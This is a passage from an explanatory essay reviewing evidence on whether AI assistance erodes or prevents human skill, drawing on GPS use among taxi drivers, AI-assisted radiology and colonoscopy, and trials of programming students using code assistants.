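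These results show that adults can build a large store of spatial knowledge through years of unaided practice, and that the brain changes as they do. They don't show that GPS shrinks the hippocampus, because nobody in the study trained with GPS for comparison. The trainees also weren't randomly assigned to study more or less, and Woollett and Maguire accept that those who qualified may have had a genetic advantage. Hippocampal size also isn't a good measure of how well an ordinary person navigates. *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?* cites two studies of healthy people that found no relation between hippocampal size and navigation ability.

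Gaining the skill also seems to weaken some other kinds of memory. The newly qualified drivers were worse than the untrained men at redrawing a complicated figure from memory after half an hour. An earlier paper, *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* (Woollett and Maguire, 2009), reports that licensed drivers also remembered fewer pairs of words. Retired drivers show the opposite pattern, which hints that the changes reverse when people stop using the skill. Airlines' recency rules for pilots also address the worry that unused skills fade.

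### What drivers do after they qualify

There is little good evidence on how much licensed taxi drivers use GPS. Soon after regulators first allowed it in black cabs, an official of the London Taxi Drivers' Association guessed that 4 or 5 percent of drivers had taken it up, perhaps more among those doing airport runs and suburban jobs, according to a Reuters report summarised by Fierce Network. That guess predates the widespread use of phones with GPS. *The reason why highly trained professional taxi drivers DON’T use a SAT-NAV* (2023), published by the trade outlet TaxiPoint, reports that Tom Hutley, a driver who makes videos about the job, works without GPS. Another TaxiPoint article gives some reasons for doing so: a driver who knows the way can set off at once, and GPS designed for ordinary motorists leaves out bus lanes and roads that only taxis may use.

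If most licensed drivers do work this way, we can't use the Knowledge to learn what happens to a skill once a tool takes over. Taxi drivers practise their skill on every fare, whereas the junior programmer would hand most of the work to the assistant after passing the test.

The bus lanes do show how unassisted skill might help someone judge a tool's output, since a driver who knows the streets can tell when GPS has missed a quicker way. Dahmani and Bohbot mention the Inuit, who traditionally navigate by wind, snowdrifts and the sky. In parts of northern Canada, the direct route on a GPS device is rarely the best one because it ignores safety, and a traveller who relies too heavily on the device may die if it breaks. These are examples rather than measurements. TaxiPoint claims in *Why the Knowledge of London taxi test remains a critical industry asset* (2026) that qualified drivers routinely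 beat GPS journey estimates, but it gives no data and speaks for a trade that the test protects from competition.

Transport for London, which runs the test, reviewed it in 2022 and has since made it more predictable. In 2025, it published a list of places and limited examiners' questions to them. TaxiPoint reports that the list changes every three months and that candidates must still study the 320 set routes. According to Transport for London's *TfL sees growth in applications for world-famous Knowledge of London* (2025), the average time to qualify fell from 5.25 years in 2020 to 3 years in 2025, partly because candidates now wait less time between appearances.

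Recruitment was a large part of the reason. By 2023/24, the number of taxi drivers had fallen 32 percent from its peak ten years earlier, and Transport for London wanted to attract more applicants. It says standards remain as rigorous as before. Cutting the wait between examinations needn't lower standards, but a fixed list might let candidates learn less of the city. To find out, someone would have to compare how well drivers who qualified before and after the change know places that aren't on the list.

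## What happens to trainee radiologists and other doctors who work with AI?

It matters much more that doctors can work without AI than that drivers can navigate without GPS, because a doctor who accepts a bad AI reading may miss a cancer, while a bad route usually delays a driver by only a few minutes. Trainees and specialists often use the same software, so researchers can look for never-skilling (failing to learn a skill) among the trainees and deskilling (losing one) among the specialists.

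### Radiology residents

Radiology residents are doctors who spend several years learning to read X-rays and other scans while senior radiologists correct their reports. A group of hospitals could find out whether AI stops residents learning by giving it to half of them for two years and then testing everyone without it, but nobody appears to have published such a trial. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) looked at skills more generally and reported that no randomised trial has followed people over the years in which expert judgment usually develops.

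In one of the smaller studies of residents using AI, *Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025), Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues asked eight residents at an Italian hospital to score lung damage from COVID-19 on 150 chest X-rays. They scored 50 without AI, 50 with a button that revealed the AI's scores, and 50 with the AI's scores always on screen. When they had the button, they pressed it for 70 percent of the X-rays. With AI, their scores were closer to an expert panel's and to one another's. The greater agreement among residents isn't good evidence of skill, though, because people who copy the same source will also agree.

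Savardi and colleagues also report that the residents were resilient to "deskilling", meaning that they didn't simply follow the AI when it made a large error. That is resistance to automation bias rather than to loss of skill. The residents took no later test without AI, so the study can't show whether they learned less by using it.

AI can also be used to teach. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes a trial in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with software scored 52 on average, those taught by an expert scored 54, and those who studied alone scored 38. With so few residents, one or two strong ones could change a group's average a lot. The scores also measure unassisted skill only if the software was off during the test.

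*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* reviews two experiments with medical students. In one, students who trained with AI on 100 X-rays got better at identifying hip fractures, and the weaker students gained most. In the other, students practised on only 15 chest X-rays, and AI made no significant difference to how well they read them.

The hip fracture result is the opposite of what happened to the third graders who read multiplication answers off a calculator, among whom the weakest lost most. One possible reason is that after the software points out a fracture, a student can study the image and learn what a break looks like, whereas the number 56 on a display doesn't show a child how to multiply 7 by 8.

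### Rules for trainees

An attempt-first rule would be easy to apply in radiology because a reading ends in a written report. The software could hide its findings until the resident saved a report, which would also give the hospital a record of what each resident saw unaided. The Italian residents could press their button before forming any view. Locking it until they entered a score would have imposed an attempt-first rule.

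Binding rules that require trainees to show they can work unaided before they use AI seem to be rare. The Association of American Medical Colleges only advises students to think before they consult AI. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reports that the executive in charge of academic programmes at Banner Health, a US hospital system, worries that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. Banner vets every AI tool before trainees get it, but trainees don't have to show any skill to use an approved tool.

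The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy recently published a curriculum on using AI safely for endoscopists, who examine the bowel with a camera, according to *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). An attempt-first rule fits endoscopy less well, because the software marks suspicious spots on live video. To follow it, a trainee would have to examine the patient twice, or examine some patients with the software off.

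### Experience and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond to bad advice. Twenty-seven radiologists sorted mammograms into standard categories of cancer risk, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
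|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the very experienced

radiologists were correct about twice as often as the others, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Only five radiologists were in the very experienced group, and years of experience are an imperfect measure of unassisted skill. The experiment gives some support to the idea that skilled people catch more errors, but it also shows that skill alone gives weak protection against them.

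Later studies have mostly examined who benefits from AI that is working normally. Less experienced readers usually benefit more. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, from Singapore, reports that AI raised the share of cancers caught from 56.9 to 61.6 percent for junior residents, from 55.4 to 64.1 percent for senior residents, and from 68.5 to 70.5 percent for consultants, though the consultants' gain could be due to chance. Even with AI, the residents caught a smaller share than the consultants did without it.

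*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, found the same tendency in several papers. In one, AI helped readers with less than five years' experience find lung nodules almost as well as those with ten or more. But many of the reviewed studies had only one reader at a given level of experience, so a difference between levels might just be a difference between two people.

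An experiment with knee scans is more informative about oversight because it also measured the AI working alone. In *Comprehensive deep learning-assisted multi-condition analysis of knee MRI studies*, the software was right 79 percent of the time. Inexperienced residents were right 72 percent of the time alone and 76 percent with its help, so they would have done slightly better by accepting all its answers. Experienced residents were right 82 percent of the time with or without it, slightly better than the software alone. Both groups' assisted scores were within a few percentage points of the software's.

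These results give reasons both for and against a competence gate. It would exclude the people whose work AI improves most, but the knee study suggests that these people are also the least useful as a check on AI. None of the results shows what residents learn.

### Nineteen endoscopists in Poland

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy. An endoscopist passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. AI software marks possible growths on the video. The usual measure of an endoscopist's quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

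*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that installed such software in late 2021. Because the centres were taking part in a larger trial, the software switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the period of about three months before installation with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after installation, while the doctors got used to the system. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

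Before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, they found them in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without AI (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3 percent (186 of 734), according to The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*. If AI caused the whole fall, using it made up for only about half of the loss. Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, also suggested that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors working without it may already have lost skill from using it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

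A change in attention seems more likely than a loss of skill, since three months is a short time for someone with decades of practice to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues describe the result as an effect on behaviour, and Scientific American reports their view that people who keep using such tools can become less motivated and less focused when they work without them. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when they had AI. A doctor used to waiting for AI to mark the screen may search less thoroughly without it. That habit might be much quicker to reverse than a real loss of skill.

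All 19 doctors would presumably have passed a competence gate. In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique instead recommends practice without AI. But these doctors were already doing nearly half of their examinations without AI when their detection rate fell. If the fall is real, such practice may not be enough on its own, which matters for any recency rule. Mori told Scientific American that there is no established solution yet.

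### Could something else explain the fall?

The study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists several possible explanations: the season, longer-term trends and changes in the kind of patient. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, also warned against concluding that AI alone was the cause.

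The patients did differ. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, and the share of women fell from 62 to 55 percent. Younger patients have fewer adenomas, which would lower the detection rate, but men have more, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after AI was introduced.

The reasons for the examinations are a bigger problem. In Pedersen and colleagues' Norwegian data, patients having a follow-up after an earlier polyp or cancer had more than twice the odds of a sizeable polyp compared with patients who came because of symptoms. In Poland, the reason was unknown for 35 percent of patients before AI and 40 percent after, which is too much missing data to adjust for properly. Zhou adds that it isn't clear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group.

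The doctors may also have been busier after the software arrived. The study covers 795 examinations from before its arrival and 1,382 examinations, with and without AI, from a period of about the same length afterward. A rushed doctor might find fewer adenomas whether or not the software is on. That would also explain why the rate with AI was no higher than the old rate without it.

Zhou points out that Budzyń and colleagues didn't report withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. It would help here because it is the usual measure of how carefully doctors look. Even if withdrawal time had fallen, though, the reason would be unclear. Doctors might have had fuller schedules, or reliance on AI might have done harm by leading them to inspect for less time.

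Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, also object that other measures of detection didn't fall significantly, which they find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This is less convincing for the total number of adenomas. The average per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, or about 20 percent, which is almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. The study was too small to rule out chance for the adenoma count.

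The objection is stronger for dangerous growths. The doctors found the same number of advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and they found six cancers before AI and eight after. Siddique notes that cancers and large polyps are easier to see. So if the doctors did get worse, it was probably at finding small growths, and the harm to patients is uncertain.

Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the fall appeared in several centres and among most of the endoscopists, which they said points to a real change in behaviour. This pattern makes it unlikely that one careless doctor caused the result, but a change in patients or workload could have affected several centres at once.

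Siddique also says that the best performers declined most. But the doctors averaged only about 40 unaided examinations each before AI, so some of those with high rates would have been lucky. Their rates would tend to drop in the next period even if AI had no effect.

The Polish adenoma detection rates were also low to begin with. Zhou compares the study's overall unaided rate of 25.7 percent with the American target of 35 percent, and doubts that the result applies to American endoscopists. At Zhou's own hospital, doctors found adenomas in 40.1 percent of examinations with AI and 41.8 percent without, and the unit stopped using the software. Where AI adds so little, a hospital worried about deskilling can go without it.

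### Taking the software away in Norway

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Mori also worked on this study. Six of the endoscopists had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The study counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

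| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced, Poland (any adenoma) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced, Norway (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced, Norway (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding a polyp hardly changed after AI. They were 0.93 times the odds before, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A modest decline is possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69 is unlikely.

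After Pedersen and colleagues accounted for differences between doctors and patients, the less experienced doctors' odds once the software was gone were 1.03 times the original odds, which is practically no change. The unadjusted final figure overstates the benefit they kept because it depends mostly on the doctors who were better from the start. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, and those three had started with below-average rates.

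This study also has weaknesses. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, so changes over time could hide an effect of AI. The 5-millimetre threshold excludes the smallest growths, which may be the ones the Polish doctors were missing. The Norwegian doctors also knew in the last phase that the software was gone, whereas the Polish doctors switched between days with and without it, which might encourage lapses of attention.

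A Japanese study makes that last explanation less likely. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) used data from a hospital that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms for three years. They matched patients examined with and without AI, 4,712 in total, and tracked detection over time. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept them up, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. Sinonquel's editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal".

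*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter to the journal, draws a more worrying conclusion from the same data. Doctors without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers, and the letter suggests that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. That harm would occur while the software is on, so it would be neither deskilling nor never-skilling. Because a cancer is hard to overlook, the patients may instead have differed in ways the matching missed. Still, the letter is a good reason not to treat the adenoma detection rate as a full measure of an endoscopist's skill.

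The Polish study points to deskilling, while the Norwegian and Japanese studies found none. The Polish result is a reason to monitor how experienced doctors perform with the software off, but it isn't strong enough to show that AI makes them worse.

### Do new endoscopists fail to learn?

None of these studies shows never-skilling, and most could not have detected it. The Polish doctors were all experts. Okumura and colleagues excluded examinations by novices. The less experienced Norwegians had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the study started, so they had already learned the basics without AI.

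However, those seven doctors were no better at finding polyps unaided after working with AI than before, even though the two sets of examinations were about 17 months apart on average. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the improvement with AI to last. Perhaps the doctors had already reached a plateau, or perhaps they would have improved if they had spent those months searching without AI. The study can't distinguish these possibilities because it had no similar group that carried on without AI.

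*The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025) compared doctors who first trained with AI to doctors who first trained without it. It looked back at 6,000 patients whom six endoscopists examined after their initial training. The doctors who had trained with AI had a detection rate 5.3 percentage points higher than the others. They also took 0.8 minutes longer to withdraw the camera, so they may have learned to look more carefully.

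This is the opposite of never-skilling, but the evidence is weak. Six thousand patients make the detection rates precise, but the comparison is between only six doctors, who could have differed in talent, teachers or patience from the start. The study describes their later work as "independent", which could mean without a supervisor rather than without AI. If some of them still had the software on, it may account for part of the higher rate.

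## Do programming students who use code assistants still learn to program?

Never-skilling is easier to study in programming than in medicine, because a programmer can learn the basics of a new tool in an hour, while learning to read X-rays takes years. Researchers can give an AI assistant to a random half of a group, then test everyone without it the same day. An hour is a tiny part of learning to program, though, so students' results in an unaided exam after a whole course also matter.

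### An hour with an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers. All had used Python for more than a year and wrote it at least weekly, but none had used Trio, a Python library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. One was a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other fetched records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and web search. Half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write the full solution if asked.

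Everyone then took a quiz without AI. It tested whether they understood the ideas behind Trio, could tell what a piece of code did, and could find faults in code. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills partly because people need them to supervise code that AI writes.

The programmers who had used AI averaged 50 percent and the others averaged 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the trial. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the difference is large, at 0.738 standard deviations. If AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that big about once in a hundred trials (p = 0.01).

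People with AI took about two minutes less on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant, which used up much of the time it could have saved. But everyone with AI finished both programs, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second.

The gap was widest on the debugging questions and narrowest on the code-reading ones. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the programmers without AI got better at debugging because they had more of it to do. They typically hit three errors, while those with AI hit one. Many of their errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, which is what the quiz tested. This comparison of question types wasn't part of the original plan, so it is weaker evidence than the overall gap. Still, the result is worrying if junior programmers are expected to catch the assistant's mistakes.

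In two pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway. For the main trial, Shen and Tamkin moved to a different recruitment platform and checked screen recordings, so cheating probably didn't affect the result.

The trial has other limits. The quiz came straight after the task, so it didn't measure what people would remember a month later. Nobody needed Trio for their job, and the researchers paid everyone a flat fee and told them to work as fast as possible, which probably encouraged people to hand the work to the assistant. The assistant was a chat window, whereas many programmers now use coding agents that edit files and run programs themselves. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to harm learning more because agents leave the person with even less to do.

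### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin also watched the recordings and sorted the people with AI by how they had used it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
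| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The seven people who asked only conceptual questions scored almost as well as the programmers who had no AI. Those who delegated all the coding to the assistant scored far lower. Those who kept asking it to fix their code scored lowest and took the longest.

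The researchers assigned the assistant at random, but people chose how to use it, so the results don't show that AI is harmless when people ask it good questions. Someone who already understood similar libraries might ask better conceptual questions and also do well on the quiz, whatever the assistant told them. Someone else might ask for repeated fixes because they were already lost. The groups are also tiny, and the 86 percent is the average of two people. Anthropic likewise says that these patterns don't establish a causal link.

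Another comparison suggests that effort alone isn't enough. Some people pasted the assistant's code into their program, while others typed it out by hand. The typists took longer but scored about the same on the quiz. People chose their own method here too, but the result fits the idea that a learner has to work something out, not just spend longer copying an answer.

### Explaining code before using it

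Researchers have to assign people to a way of using AI to find out whether it protects learning. Sankaranarayanan (2026) did this with 78 novices, mostly undergraduates and the rest recent coding bootcamp graduates, in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts*. "Epistemic debt" means having working code that you don't understand, which becomes a problem when the code breaks.

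The novices knew some JavaScript but had no professional experience with React, a framework for web applications. They had 90 minutes to build an application in which students could browse courses, enrol and see timetable clashes. One group worked without AI, another used an AI code editor freely, and a third used the same editor but had to explain how the AI's code worked before adding any of it. A second AI model marked each explanation from 1 to 5. Anyone who scored below 3 got a hint and had to try again. People needed 2.4 attempts on average.

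Then Sankaranarayanan took the AI away and deliberately introduced a fault into everyone's application. The original code waited for the database to confirm an enrolment and undid the change if something went wrong. The damaged code did neither, so a course would appear on the student's timetable and vanish when the page reloaded. The novices had 30 minutes to find and fix the fault.

| Group (26 people each) | Score for working features | Average building time | Fixed the fault without AI |
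|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 65.2% | 88 min | 18 |
| Unrestricted AI | 92.4% | 48 min | 6 |
| AI, with explanations required | 89.1% | 65 min | 16 |

The people with unrestricted AI built the best applications, but their group had the fewest people who could repair a fault in their application. The people who had to explain the code built applications about as good, and most could repair the fault. They took 16 minutes longer than the unrestricted group but still finished well before the people with no AI.

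Sankaranarayanan calls the requirement an "Explanation Gate". Unlike a competence gate, it didn't make people show unassisted skill before getting help. The AI wrote the code first, and the person then had to understand it. If the result holds up, it is some evidence against competence gates, because people who had AI from the start of the building task later repaired the fault nearly as often as people who had built without it.

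However, the explanations may have given people an unfair advantage. The editor asked them how the code handled "state updates" (changes to the data the application keeps track of), and the fault was in a state update. Of the people in this group who fixed it, 64 percent said the explanations were the only reason they knew where to look. Explaining the code may have taught them how it worked, or the editor's questions may have drawn their attention to the part that was about to break. A fairer test would include a fault that the questions hadn't touched on.

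The group without AI is also hard to compare with the others. They had met only 42 percent of the requirements when time ran out, so some of them may have been looking for the fault in a smaller program, or in an enrolment feature that had never fully worked. Like Shen and Tamkin, Sankaranarayanan tested people immediately. Comparing the two AI groups avoids the problem of unfinished programs, and the difference between them is large.

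Six people with unrestricted AI did fix the fault. While building, they had asked the AI for explanations about four times on average, and the others in their group had hardly asked at all. This resembles the pattern in Shen and Tamkin's trial, and in both studies people chose for themselves whether to ask.

### Remembering and understanding your own code

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) gave 55 computer science students, mostly beginners, half an hour for three exercises in the language C. Some had ChatGPT, and the others had Google with its AI features switched off. The students with ChatGPT scored 89 percent on the exercises, against 69 percent for the others. They scored lower on questions about the exercises straight afterwards, with 41 percent against 53 percent, and when tested again two days later, with 39 percent against 52 percent.

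The gap stayed about the same, so the students with ChatGPT seem to have learned less in the first place and then forgotten at about the same rate as the others. After two days, 12 of the 29 students with ChatGPT couldn't recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with one of the 26 others.

Some of the questions were about details of the students' own solutions, and a student who has forgotten those details might still be able to write the program again. The students without ChatGPT also spent about 24 minutes on the exercises, compared with 16 for the others, so the extra time may explain some of the gap. The gap would still matter, since saving time is one of the main reasons people use AI.

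Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) measured understanding more directly in *(Im)Paired Programming*. They asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Half had a coding agent that edited their files, and they could accept or reject its changes. The other half had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. None of the students knew that they would be asked questions about the code afterwards.

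The students with the agent built better games and finished sooner, but they understood their own code much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Those who approved the agent's changes file by file understood more than those who never stopped to review them. But the careful reviewers also knew more about web development beforehand, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. Students may learn much less from reading the agent's code than from writing it themselves.

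Everyone then had to add features to their game with only the chatbot to help. The two groups did about equally well, but the students who had used the agent started from better code. Once Balepur and colleagues accounted for that, the students who had written their own code did better. The harm is easy to miss in practice, because a team that judged these students by their finished work would have seen no problem in either task.

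Everyone in the experiment had some kind of AI, so it can't show how using an agent compares with having no help. It also tested how well students understood one program, and someone can misunderstand a program without having become a worse programmer.

### Results that show no harm

The early evidence was more reassuring. The review *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial published in 2023 by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, in which 69 beginners aged 10 to 17 learned Python over ten sessions. Some could use Codex, an early OpenAI model that turned written instructions into code. Codex improved their coding while they had it. Bergh and Vassar report that it made no significant difference to how much they retained, either immediately or a week later. A trial this small could miss a moderate effect, but it lasted much longer than the experiments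 that found harm.

Pooled results also show little harm on average. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of people learning to program, with 1,069 participants. When the final exam allowed AI, students who had learned with AI did much better than those who had learned without it, by 0.76 standard deviations. When the exam didn't allow AI, the two groups did about the same (−0.06, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.24).

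Although the average was near zero, the results varied a great deal from study to study, so some classes may have learned less with AI and others more. Only four of the ten studies were experiments. Maier and colleagues stopped searching in early December 2025, so the average doesn't include the trials by Shen and Tamkin, Sankaranarayanan, or Bergh and Vassar.

AI did harm in a one-hour experiment but not in these studies, probably in part because the experiments gave people a single chance to learn, and AI did the work they would have learned from. Students on a course also have lectures, other exercises and an exam to revise for, so they can make up for an assignment that AI wrote. Calculators also did harm mainly when they replaced practice.

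### Whole courses

If that explanation is right, the harm should show up in a course where AI takes over most of the practice. Study length made no significant difference to the result in the ten studies that Maier and colleagues pooled, but only three lasted more than ten weeks, which is too few to rule out a difference.

*Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (Fowles, Falor and colleagues, 2026) describes an introductory Python course at Utah State University that lifted its ban on AI in autumn 2025. Its 96 students could use any AI tool for their assignments. After each weekly assignment, they had to explain their code to a teaching assistant in a 15-minute interview, which counted for 70 percent of the mark. A student who missed the interview got zero for the whole assignment.

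The students took the same two supervised multiple-choice exams as students on the course in 2023 and 2024. Their average scores were between 0.15 percent lower and 2.4 percent higher than the earlier students', and none of the differences was significant. So a term of permitted AI use didn't noticeably lower unaided exam results.

But the course also changed in other ways at the same time. Students watched lectures at home and worked on exercises in class, and the interviews gave them a strong reason to understand their code. Either change might have offset some harm from AI. Students in earlier years may also have used AI despite the ban. In 2024, before the course allowed AI, students pasted 61 percent of the characters in their assignments, compared with 68 percent afterward. Pasting includes moving your own code around, so these figures don't measure AI use exactly, but they suggest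 that the comparison between years is between some AI use and somewhat more.

Students also spent as long on their assignments as before and typed about as much. Fowles and colleagues think the interviews motivated students to keep working on the code. If so, AI didn't replace much of their practice, which would help explain why their exam results didn't fall.

The exams tested skills such as knowing Python syntax and working out what a piece of code would do, but didn't ask students to write or repair a program. Shen and Tamkin found the smallest gap on code reading and the largest on debugging, so exams like these could miss the main harm. A student could do well on them and still fail to find the planted fault that a junior programmer must locate before using the code assistant.

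*Integrating Large Language Models and Evaluating Student Outcomes* (2025) describes another course, which taught more than 500 beginners to program with AI from the start. They did about as well as earlier students on questions about reading code. The groups of students who usually struggle in introductory courses also struggled in this course's exams, but not in the large projects where they could use AI, so the project results did not show the difference in unassisted skill.

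So teachers who allow AI can't rely on assignments to judge who is learning. The same problem affects any rule that depends on knowing a person's skill, including one that withholds AI until the person can do the work unaided.

We can't tell from these courses what happens when students use a coding agent for a whole term. Most of the studies that Maier and colleagues pooled used OpenAI models, often through a chat window, and Fowles and colleagues didn't compare different kinds of tools. An agent can do more of an assignment than a chatbot can, so students might get much less practice unless something like an interview makes them study the result.

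### Did knowing how to program protect people?

Among the third graders, calculators harmed only those who lacked the skill, as the case for a competence gate requires. The evidence from programming is less clear.

Everyone in Shen and Tamkin's trial could already program, and 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic calls them mostly junior. They would probably have passed a general test of Python, but those with AI still learned less about Trio. The programmers without AI scored higher at every level of experience. The least experienced group had only four people, so the trial can't show whether the gap was smaller for more experienced programmers, but years of coding didn't remove it.

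This is a serious problem for a rule that withholds AI help only until people first show they can work unaided. Programmers constantly have to learn new libraries, and a Python expert may be a beginner with the Trio library. To protect learning, the company would have to switch the assistant off again whenever a programmer moved on to something unfamiliar, which is often when help is most useful.

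Shen and Tamkin's trial measured only new learning, not whether the programmers got worse at the Python they already knew, so it doesn't show that a gate is useless. If the company only cares that programmers can find ordinary faults, a gate might ensure that they learn to do so before they rely on the assistant, even if AI later slows their learning of new libraries.

In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who knew more about web development understood their code better, whichever AI they used. This doesn't show that knowledge cancels the effect of the agent, because a skilled student with an agent might understand more than a novice with one but less than if they had written the code themselves. Among students who had the agent, prior knowledge also made no clear difference to how good the game was, so you couldn't tell from the finished game who had understood its code.

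Bergh and Vassar found no significant relationship between their students' programming experience and their scores. But this doesn't show whether experience changed the effect of ChatGPT. Nearly all the students had a year or less of experience with C, so there were no skilled C programmers to compare them with.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues report the result that most favours withholding AI until students can program unaided. Children who had done better on an initial test in Scratch, a simple language in which children build programs from blocks, did significantly better on the later tests if they had learned with Codex. So AI may help people more once they know the basics. But withholding it is worthwhile only if early access also harms people who don't yet know the basics, and the children with Codex did no worse overall than those without it.

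*How Does LLM-powered Coding Assistance Shape Incidental Learning?* (Tran-Le, Thomas and colleagues) found the opposite pattern with an assistant that refused to give full solutions. Nineteen students solved one problem alone, a second with hints from the assistant, and a third alone. Novices improved more between the two unaided problems than advanced students did. Every student had the assistant, so the novices may have just benefited more from practice. But if the hints did help, withholding all AI until students can program unaided would take the hints away from the novices, who gained most.

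Advanced courses would be a good place to look for students whose prior skill protects them. *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) covers upper-level courses that allowed AI and gave students written quizzes on their assignments. All the students who answered a survey said the assignments had helped them understand the material. This is weak evidence of learning, because people can be wrong about what they have learned, as the students with the letter calculator were.

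A better experiment would include both beginners and experienced programmers, give AI to a random half of each group, and test everyone without it weeks later. It would need to measure both a skill the experienced programmers already had and one that was new to everyone. If AI harmed only the beginners, it would make sense to withhold it until a person passed a test. If it also slowed experienced programmers when they learned something new, as Shen and Tamkin's results suggest, it would be better to base limits on whether a person is trying to learn the task at hand than on whether they once passed a test.

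## Is withholding help better than giving less of it?

A company can protect a junior programmer's learning without switching off the code assistant, for example by setting it to give hints or to answer only after the programmer has tried. Learners lose more help under a competence gate than under either of these measures, because they get none until they pass, so a gate is worth having only if it protects their skill better. Most of the relevant trials took place in classrooms or online, and the most useful ones tested people without AI afterwards.

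### Hints instead of answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 spent four 90-minute sessions on maths. Some pupils practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but guided pupils towards the answer instead of giving it. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

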